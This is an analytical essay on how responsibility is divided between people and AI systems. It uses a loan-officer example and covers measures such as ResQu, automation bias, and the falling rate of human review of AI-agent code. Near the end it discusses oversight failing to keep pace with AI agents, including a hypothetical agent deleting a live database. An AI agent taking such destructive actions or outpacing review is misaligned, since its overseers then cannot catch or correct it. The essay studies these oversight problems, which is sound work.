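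In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) extends responsibility to society as a whole. She follows the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel in holding that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares a duty to identify common problems and see that someone deals with them. She also adopts the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea that everyone who helps sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, to a degree that depends on their power. This includes the system's victims, and one of her examples is the people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label training data on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level.

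Buddeberg focuses mainly on the future and wants to supplement individual liability, not replace it. In the bank case, her approach would not determine whom a rejected applicant could sue, but it would lead citizens to ask whether lenders should use such models at all, a question that might never come up in an inquiry into one officer's clicks.

### Who can pay and who can change things

Blaming an organisation can let the people in it escape responsibility. A fine may cost shareholders money while the managers who caused the trouble keep their jobs. But List also holds members responsible if they knowingly and willingly carried out the harmful act, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. The manager who set the officer's quota could not avoid responsibility by blaming the bank. List also reports a suggestion that professional rules could bar people guilty of misconduct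 from practising. In Tempe, however, prosecutors charged the operator but not the organisation.

An organisation can usually do more about a harm than its employees can. The loan officer can't compensate thousands of applicants or replace the model, but the bank can. But the vendor could also correct the model for all its customers, and a regulator could require it to. A much larger group could also share the cost. Nyholm describes a proposal by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that all users of automated cars should pay for crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all create the same risk and only luck determines whose car hurts somebody.

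The bank and the vendor are separate companies, and a contract to supply software doesn't make them a single agent. If the applicants win compensation, the companies may still argue about who pays how much. The vendor will want to show that the officer used her own judgment, and the bank may reply that the model left her little to decide. To settle that argument, somebody would have to estimate how much she contributed.

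## Can the human's contribution be measured?

A measure of the loan officer's contribution would be useful to both the bank and its vendor, who could otherwise argue about it for years. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several ways to calculate it. One method takes a single event and counts how many other things would have had to change for the outcome to depend on the person's act. Another measures how well the machine's output predicts the person's choices over a long run of decisions. An officer who confirms everything the model recommends gets the highest possible score by the first method and the lowest by the second.

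### Counting what would have had to change

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of his voters could have made him lose by switching sides. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have done so, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count the fewest other things that would have to change before one person's act made the difference. If that number is N, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1). Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0.

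Each of the winner's voters in the 6–5 election scores 1, because switching that one vote would change the result. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch before any one remaining vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

Suppose an automated car and its driver crash because neither brakes, and either could have prevented the crash by braking. N is 0 for each, so both score 1. In a second crash, the driver and the car both make an error, and either error alone would have caused the crash. Correcting one error would have made no difference unless the other had also been corrected, so N is 1 for each and both score 1/2.

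The scores in the second crash happen to add up to 1, but those in the first add up to 2, and the eleven voters' scores add up to almost 2. They are not shares of a whole, so nobody could use them to split a bill. (Juries that divide fault by percentage also consider how careless each party was, which Chockler and Halpern leave out.)

The total can also be less than 1. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy scores only 1/2, even though her rock did all the damage, and Billy scores 0. The same reasoning applies to Kiener's example, in which Dan's settings made a car speed up and Carol's faulty backup would have done the same if his settings hadn't. Dan would score 1/2 and Carol 0. A fault that had no effect doesn't seem like a good reason to halve Dan's responsibility.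 Kiener's view, that Dan answers for the whole crash, seems better here.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility to account for what a person knew. They average her degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that what someone should have known may matter more in law. They deliberately leave out intentions and the other options a person had, so they do not offer either number as a moral verdict.

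There is some evidence that people judge their teammates in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado of a group game in which players counted triangles. The measure was better than two simpler rules at predicting how people assigned responsibility. One rule was based only on whether a player had made the difference, and the other only on how far a player's count was from the right answer.

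At the bank, the officer and the model both score 1 for every refusal, because a different decision by either one would have stopped the letter. The officer scores 1 whether she studied the file or clicked without reading it. The score fairly describes her power over one letter, but the bank and the vendor disagree about how she used that power over thousands of letters.

Douer and Meyer raise a similar objection. The measure applies to one known set of actions and one outcome, but a system's designer needs to know what its operator will contribute on average, in situations that nobody can predict exactly.

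### How much the machine leaves open

Their own measure, ResQu, defines contribution in terms of predictability. An analyst, for example, might have to guess whether the officer will approve or refuse the next applicant. Entropy, written H, measures the analyst's uncertainty. It is zero if the officer always does the same thing and one bit, the maximum for two options, if she approves and refuses equally often.

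Let X be the officer's choice and Y the model's recommendation. H(X) is the analyst's uncertainty about her choice when he knows nothing else about the case, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty he still has after seeing the recommendation. Douer and Meyer define the human's share as

H(X|Y) / H(X)

The human's share is 0 if an analyst can always predict her action from the AI's recommendation, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help the analyst predict it at all.

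Suppose the model recommends refusing half of all applicants, and the officer follows 90% of its recommendations to approve and 90% of its recommendations to refuse. She then refuses half the applicants, so H(X) is one bit. Once the analyst sees the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that her decision matches it, so the remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits and her share is about 47%. If she follows the recommendation 99% of the time, her share is about 8%.

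An officer who overrides one recommendation in ten has a share of 47%, which doesn't mean that she decided nearly half the cases herself. Her share is much higher than her override rate because the formula measures how hard her choices are to predict, and even occasional overrides make them much harder to predict.

To calculate the share from a bank's records, one can rewrite it as (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two choices taken together. The original ResQu paper gives this formula correctly, but two later papers, on the laboratory experiments and the dairy study described below, misprint it by subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y). The misprint makes no difference in the example above, because both entropies are one bit, but it can give a wrong answer if the officer and the model refuse at different rates.

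Douer and Meyer first applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who decides whether to attack. The operator and the machine each have their own evidence, and the operator also sees the machine's classification. The operator's share depended mainly on which of them was better at telling targets from non-targets. It was below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good, and close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good.

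When the operator and the machine were equally good, the operator's share was 40–60% if both were accurate and 60–80% if both were poor, because a poor machine's advice is hardly worth following. A high share can therefore simply mean that the operator has no competent help.

The operator's share also rose when the designers and the operator disagreed about which mistakes were worse. An operator who is most worried about hitting civilians should rely less on a machine whose designers mainly worried about missing a target, even if the machine is much more accurate than the operator. In one of Douer and Meyer's comparisons, a large disagreement raised the operator's share from under 10% to 40–50%.

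The operator's share was the same whether they had to approve each attack or could only stop it, because they had the same information and options either way. But this result assumes a perfectly rational operator and ignores time. If a real operator looks away for ten seconds, the attack goes ahead only if it doesn't need approval.

### Two experiments with students

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests whether people behave as the formula predicts. In the experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automatic classifier had judged the item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two points for accepting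 a defective one.

The rectangles were hard to tell apart for half the students and easier for the other half. Every student worked with both a weak classifier, right 69% of the time, and a strong one, right 87%.

A second experiment gave all 30 students the hard rectangles and used two strong classifiers. One balanced the two kinds of mistake as a sensible student would. The other was overcautious, catching almost every defective item but also flagging 65% of the intact ones.

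| Experiment | Rectangles | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| First | Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| First | Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| First | Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Hard | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Hard | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

The students' measured shares rose and fell much as the model predicted, with a correlation of 0.98, but the predictions were too low in five of the six rows. They were more than 30 points too low in both rows where students with hard rectangles used a strong classifier that shared their priorities.

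Those students relied too much on their own judgment. In the first experiment, the classifier alone told defective items from intact ones better than the students and the strong classifier did together, so the students would have done better to copy the coloured square every time. Their share in the decisions was larger than the model's recommended share, and this made the decisions worse. A bank that treated a high share as proof of good oversight could reward officers for ignoring an AI system that was better than they were.

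The students also rated their own contribution, and on average their ratings followed the measured shares closely. But the ratings seemed to depend more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed. The students learned after every item whether they had been right, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a loan was sound, and she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. She would probably find it harder to judge her own contribution than the students did.

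### The control room in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure at a cheese factory in Israel, which stores its milk in 30 large containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and indicates that a container is empty when it still has milk in it. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

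The alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a container was empty was right about nine times in ten. So even when an operator suspects a false alert, the container is empty more than 99.7% of the time.

To check an alert, the operator has to leave the control room for 15 minutes and climb a ladder. If the container turns out to be empty, the delay costs the factory 750 shekels. Flushing a container that still has milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. On these figures, checking a suspicious alert costs about 748 shekels on average and obeying it costs about 11, so the cheapest policy is to obey every alert. An operator who does so adds nothing to what the sensor has already determined, and has a share of zero.

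The researchers then described a hypothetical mistake to five employees with different jobs. On a busy morning, an alert comes in for a container that the shift supervisor filled half an hour earlier. The supervisor is out of the room. The operator flushes the container, and the factory has to throw away 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator who answered the questionnaire thought the operator in the scenario had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker held that operator fully responsible.

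The four employees in the second group had a point, although Douer and colleagues see their answers, which they call anecdotal, as a sign of bias. The figure of 99.975% is an average over all alerts, and an alert half an hour after filling is far more suspicious than most because a full container usually lasts about four hours. The operator may not have known when the supervisor filled the container, but he could have called and asked, as the real shift supervisor pointed out.

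The calculation allowed for only two responses, obeying the alert or climbing the ladder. If it had included a quick call, the best policy might have been to call about some alerts, and the operator's share might not have been zero. The result therefore depends on which options the analyst thinks of. The employees may also have understood the question differently. A manager who calls an operator "responsible for the losses" may mean that the operator's job was to prevent them, which is role responsibility rather than causal responsibility.

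Douer and Meyer (2022) put people in pairs for a laboratory study, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. One person made decisions with the help of an automated system while the other watched. Both judged the decision-maker's overall share similarly. But decision-makers tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations, and observers took too little account of how capable the system was. If the same happens at the bank, the officer's managers will tend to overestimate her contribution. Douer and Meyer suggest showing both groups figures for performance and for the human's share, which might help if the figures were right.

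### Judging a single decision

This share is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't show how much the officer contributed to a particular applicant's rejection. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) tried to measure the human's contribution to a single outcome. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk system, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Whether they deserved to lose their jobs depends partly on how often such warnings were false, because people who receive many false alarms have good reason to ignore some.

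Douer and Meyer propose two measures for a single decision. The first is the person's share of the information behind it. In their example, a system flags a case as a "signal", meaning one the person should accept, but she rejects it. The chance of a signal is 72% given only the system's flag, 1% given only what the person observed, and 8% given both. Because 8% is much closer to 1% than to 72%, most of the useful information came from the person, and the measure gives her a share of 79%.

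The second measure is how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew. With an 8% chance of a signal, rejecting the case had a much higher expected payoff than accepting it, so her decision gets the maximum score of 1. The case turned out to be a signal, and she lost 20 points. The decision was thus mostly her doing, but it was not a mistake. Using two measures has an advantage over a single score because it separates contribution from fault.

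Both measures have weaknesses. The first describes how a rational person would have combined the evidence, but the records usually show only what the operator did, not how she decided. The second uses an exponential formula, so its result depends on the unit in which the analyst counts payoffs. An option worth one pound less than the best one scores 37% in pounds and practically zero in pence. Unless the unit is fixed in advance, opposing experts in a lawsuit could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

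Another difficulty is that people's abilities change during the day. Saad and Meyer (2023) model this in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*. They found that a system must be very accurate to have much influence on people, and that even then it is unlikely to sway someone who is also very accurate. A person's share of the responsibility is sensitive to changes in her ability, for example from fatigue, and Saad and Meyer call the result a "Responsibility Cliff". A loan officer might contribute a good deal in the morning and very little by late afternoon, and her average for the day would not show this change.

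The way an organisation introduces a system may also affect the human's share of the contribution. Saad and Meyer, in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapted an existing model to include how users learn about the automation's role, and ran an experiment with 400 participants. If presentation does change behaviour, a bank could alter its officer's share without changing the software, by describing the system as a second opinion instead of the standard procedure.

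### Random overrides and independent agreement

Two imaginary loan officers show the main problem with ResQu. The first never reads a file and overrides the model whenever her watch shows the last six seconds of a minute, which is 10% of the time. Her share is 47%, the same as that of the officer in the earlier example who overrode one recommendation in ten.

This happens because Douer and Meyer assume the system has no internal random noise, and so count everything that the machine's output doesn't explain as the human's contribution. Carelessness and tiredness raise the score as much as good judgment does. If the bank used the score to check that its officers were paying attention, they could raise it without opening a file. But an officer who always did the opposite of what the model recommended would score zero, because the analyst could predict her decisions perfectly.

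The second officer reads every file before she looks at the recommendation, and she always reaches the same answer as the model. Her share is also zero. Douer and Meyer could reply that they are measuring her *unique* contribution, and that the bank would have made the same decisions without her. That helps the bank decide whether to keep paying for a second opinion. But the bank would also have made the same decisions without the model, and the formula still gives the human no share.

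The problem remains even when the officer and the model sometimes disagree. Suppose half the applicants are bad risks, and the officer and the model each judge 90% of applicants correctly, with independent errors. The officer never looks at the model's output. They still agree 82% of the time, because both are usually right, and her share is only 68% even though she ignores the model. If each were right 99% of the time, her share would be 14%. An officer who ignores the model therefore becomes harder to distinguish from one who obeys it as both become more accurate.

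To distinguish the two, the bank would have to find out what she would have decided without the recommendation. It could hide the recommendation on randomly chosen files and see whether her decisions changed. It could also slip in test files with plainly wrong recommendations. The first test would still miss any gradual drift in her judgement towards the model's criteria.

A ResQu score calculated from ordinary records is therefore most useful as a reason to look further. If the score is low, the bank should find out whether the officer agrees with the AI's recommendations or just accepts them without considering them, and if it is high, whether her overrides improve the decisions.

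### Tracing who shaped the work

These formulas suit a choice between two options, because there is a single output to predict, but not an essay that a student writes with a chatbot over twenty exchanges. She may type every word herself but take the central argument from the chatbot, or she may decide everything and use the chatbot only to type, and the finished essay could look the same in both cases.

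Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a tool called CoTrace that analyses the conversation instead of the finished work. It uses a language model to do the following:

1. Identify what the person and the AI are trying to produce, and divide each message into separate actions.
2. List the requirements that the result should meet, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and record who introduced or changed each one.
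3. Judge whether something the other party did earlier, such as asking a question or showing a draft, led to the requirement.
4. Add up these contributions for each party.

The researchers applied it to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI systems did almost all the work of carrying out instructions but only 11–26% of the work of shaping goals. They contributed more to the details. In a comparison with other software, chatbots introduced about a third of the specific requirements in academic writing and nearly half in data analysis.

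The AI systems also influenced people indirectly. The researchers examined 30 requirements that users had introduced, and in 60% of cases the user had thought of the requirement after seeing something the AI had produced, such as a draft. A record of who typed each requirement would credit those requirements entirely to the user.

An AI system that contributes little to the goals can still contribute much of the harm. If a bank manager asked a chatbot for a policy that would reduce bad loans, the goal would be hers. But if the chatbot suggested requiring a minimum number of years at one address, and that rule excluded a protected group, the discrimination would have come from a detail the chatbot supplied.

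The shares also depend heavily on how people use the system. In simulations where a second AI system played the user, vague instructions raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%. Assistants that had to send a message before each action contributed 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% for those that could act without one. So a manager who gives vague instructions gets a smaller share than one who spells everything out. It would be strange if this made her less answerable for the result, since she left the details to the machine.

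In one study, ten people planned trips with a chatbot. After seeing CoTrace's analysis, they rated their own contribution to carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale than before. One said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that people misjudge their contribution, but they acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have swayed the participants.

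Manual checks found the tool's labels more than 90% accurate, but accurate labels don't settle how much the human contributed. If the AI proposes something the user already had in mind, the conversation shows only that the AI mentioned it first. The same problem arises with the officer who agrees with the model.

People who accept the same trace may still disagree about what to conclude from it. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to review the same coursework conversations. They largely agreed about how the students had used AI, but one assistant gave a student 0 while the other left the same student's mark at 100. Kim and colleagues say that the tool's scores are estimates and do not measure responsibility.

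Ye discusses CoTrace and argues that no trace can settle who is accountable. Ye is most concerned with "unowned judgment", where AI has shaped a decision or an evaluation and no person or institution is willing to take responsibility for it. One of Ye's examples is the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which banned AI from one track of its peer review. The organisers used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with suspect reviews. The hidden prompts could show that a reviewer had used AI, but not which criticisms came from it.

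Keeping records can also change how people behave. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but often hid it because colleagues might think them lazy. Workers who expect records of their AI use to count against them have a reason to use private tools that their employer can't track, so the employer's records may be least complete where AI did the most. For example, a loan officer afraid of looking idle might paste files into a chatbot on her own phone.

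Ye proposes ownership checkpoints instead of complete records. An institution would pick out the decisions for which somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. At the bank, an officer might have to give her own reasons for any refusal close to the cut-off. The officer with a ResQu share of zero could do that, because she read every file even though she always agreed with the model, while the officer with a 47% share could not, because she decided when to override the model by looking at her watch.

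Ye illustrates the proposal with examples but has not tested it. The officer could easily fake a checkpoint that only required her to tick a box, so someone would sometimes have to ask her to explain her reasons.

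## Can a human supervisor change the outcome?

Ye's checkpoints would make the loan officer take responsibility for her refusals, which is fair only if she could have stopped the wrong ones. Nyholm holds a driver responsible for an automated car partly because the driver would take over if necessary. Matthias argues that supervision can be impossible even with a person present, and Elish says that people blame supervisors anyway. If supervisors can usually catch a bad output, it can be fair to blame one who didn't try, and fewer harms leave a responsibility gap. If they can't, either whoever designed the job is to blame or nobody is.

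Almost any supervisor can change an outcome. Even an officer who arbitrarily overrides one in ten of the model's outputs does so. To be at fault for failing to prevent a harm, a supervisor must also be able to tell bad outputs from good ones in time to intervene.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make it harder for a human supervisor to change the outcome. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These include dealing with failures, which is often the hardest part of the job.

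The operator also loses the practice that would prepare her to take over. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has watched a machine for years may perform like a beginner again. But she takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for using it. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had learned by running plants by hand, and she worried that their successors would lack this experience. The junior pilots of Air France 447, who had spent most of their careers monitoring a computer, are an example of what she feared.

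To take over, even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly gets no such preparation.

Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

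Bainbridge's most basic objection was that checking a computer's decisions is "an impossible task", even for a supervisor who never gets bored. Companies install a computer because it makes some decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

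The loan officer has more time than a plant operator, because a refusal can wait while she reads the file. But if the model predicts defaults better than she does, her disagreement with it is only weak evidence that it has made a mistake.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She also proposed making the computer decide at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. She draws on other people's studies and on examples, and doesn't estimate how often supervisors fail.

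### Taking over a car

The driver of a partly automated car has very little time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. At 70 mph, a car travels about 125 metres in four seconds. Grabbing the wheel may be quick, but she also needs to know what is in the next lane. Bainbridge cites research showing that operators take time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves.

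Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can shut down from those that someone must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A car on a motorway is closer to the aircraft, because stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. She thought the response had to be automatic for failures that develop within seconds and without warning, and that nobody should build the system if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

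How much control a driver has therefore depends on whether her job is to watch the road or wait for an alert. In Tempe, the alert came too late for anyone to respond, but Uber had told its safety driver to watch the road. If a manufacturer tells drivers they may look away, it has to give them enough warning to understand the traffic and take the wheel. If it doesn't, it is hard to blame the drivers.

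### Deferring too much and overriding badly

Supervisors with plenty of time can still fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, the person does nothing because the system gave no alert, as the loan officer would if she missed a pattern of discrimination that the software didn't flag. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it, as the loan officer would if she refused an applicant whose file plainly showed that the score was wrong.

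In one of Green's examples, police in London used a live facial recognition system, and officers judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Nobody had ordered them to accept the matches. Green also cites research showing that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

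Some of this deference is sensible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that when a system rarely fails, it is rational to focus on other things. When nothing bad happens for a long time, this habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". It is then difficult to say when a supervisor becomes blameworthy, because she may have had good reasons for each small reduction in her checking and still end up checking almost nothing.

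Supervisors also make the mistake of overriding an algorithm when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased the number of people detained. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges clearly could change the outcome, but in Green's view they typically used that power badly.

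The evidence is mixed. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Perhaps they had information about the families that the algorithm lacked. If so, the loan officer would be most useful where she can get information that isn't available to the model, for example by phoning an applicant about a gap in his income.

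### Do pairs beat the better partner?

Researchers can test supervision more generally by comparing how well a person, a machine, and the two together do the same task. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or machine did better alone.

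Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average pair ahead of about 70% of people working alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system by itself, pairs did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

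The second figure is less certain than the first. It comes from a small part of the data, and the results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Part of the shortfall may also be a statistical artefact. If a person and a machine are equally good, one of them will usually score higher by luck, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. Still, two almost separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction.

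Pairs did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the work. The bank could try this by letting the model decide routine files and giving the officer those with missing or unusual information. But the researchers call such patterns exploratory, since experiments that divided the labour may also have differed in other ways. They also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, which seems to conflict with Green's evidence. The two findings are compatible if explanations mainly persuade people to follow a system that is usually right. That would raise their average score but make them worse at catching its mistakes.

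These experiments measure average performance, but organisations often appoint supervisors to prevent rare disasters. A supervisor who slightly lowers a system's accuracy could still be worthwhile if she stopped one catastrophic error a year, though someone would need to show that she does. A supervisor who defers to a more accurate machine, like the radiologist who accepted the wrong diagnosis, is hard to blame when the machine is wrong.

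### Oversight as a cover for bad tools

Green mainly criticizes how governments act on their faith in human supervision. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that the official should be able to override the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm. Green argues that letting officials override algorithms often makes decisions worse, that the usual ways of helping officials understand them don't work, and that people rarely manage to weigh the information as these policies suggest.

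Green concludes that these policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency that doubts an algorithm's accuracy can adopt it anyway by promising that a person will check it. If the person can't do that reliably, the promise only quietens critics. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult risk scores when sentencing, provided the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

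The promise also shifts blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but he thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility. This is Elish's moral crumple zone, but here a rule intended as a safeguard helps to create it.

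Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its staff can supervise it, rather than let it run alone. The agency would test the arrangement on members of the public, then on the professionals who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green would let the algorithm decide mostly alone where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and would keep it out where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

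His case against supervision is stronger than his case about its political effects. He gives good examples of officials using human oversight to reassure people, but he doesn't measure whether people were reassured, or whether governments would otherwise have rejected the tools. Some of the failures of supervision may also be fixable. He cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. These doubts don't undermine his view that the agency should have to prove that supervision works before relying on it.

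### Approving the work of AI agents

Most of this evidence concerns systems that produce one recommendation at a time. An AI agent carries out a whole task, such as writing and testing a piece of software, and the supervisor may see only the result. The evaluation group METR tests models on tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

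The exact task lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on how long people take to do the tasks. The estimated speed of improvement hardly changed, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even so, the amount of work behind each approval is growing much faster than anyone's ability to read it.

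Much of the progress has been in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so a supervisor could leave much of this work to automatic tests. Models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The supervisor therefore has to judge the work that tests can't check, much as the operators Bainbridge described were left with the tasks that designers couldn't automate.

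He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The average developer proposed 21 code changes per month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

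| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. This might mean that the automated reviewers were good enough, or that the human reviews no longer being done had never caught much. If so, a reviewer who approved changes without reading them made little difference, and her causal responsibility for later faults is small. But developers reverse only the mistakes they notice, and He and colleagues say that their measures miss many defects and any long-term decline in the code, and that they can't rule out harm to quality.

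*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes figures from the software company Faros AI, which studied over 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, spent 91% more time on reviews and had 9% more bugs. But if the 9% is the increase in total bugs, the number of bugs per change fell by almost half.

A similar shift is under way in open-source AI software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed changes to this software at 224 organisations. For changes without signs of AI, the rate stayed at about 80%. For contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Ordinary AI-assisted changes had a slightly lower rate than the rest, but the difference disappeared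 when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Running many agents at once may therefore end human review, though using AI doesn't seem to do so in itself.

Reviewers now use AI too. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes deserved their attention. This may be the only way to keep up. But a reviewer may then see an agent's work mainly through another system's summary, and if both systems miss the same fault, she is unlikely to find it.

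Approval can mean that a reviewer examined a change and would defend it, or merely that she had no objection. At twice the workload, it is more likely to mean the second. A lack of comments doesn't prove neglect, since a careful reader may find nothing to say. A study by He and colleagues also found that reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored changes than on similar ones and took about 20% longer over them, so they had not given up. But someone who investigates a failure a year later can't tell from an approval alone whether the reviewer would have defended the change or just didn't object to it.

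Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that agents can act faster than human oversight can intercept them. They also point out that an agent can delete a company's live database only if somebody gave it permission to. The person who set the permissions therefore had real control, but exercised it before the agent acted. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. Whoever makes that decision may have more influence over the outcome than any reviewer, and should answer for it.

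### What real control would require

Meaningful human control is a standard for deciding whether people have enough control over a system. The phrase became popular in debates about autonomous weapons, where, as Green notes, people support it without agreeing on what it requires. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

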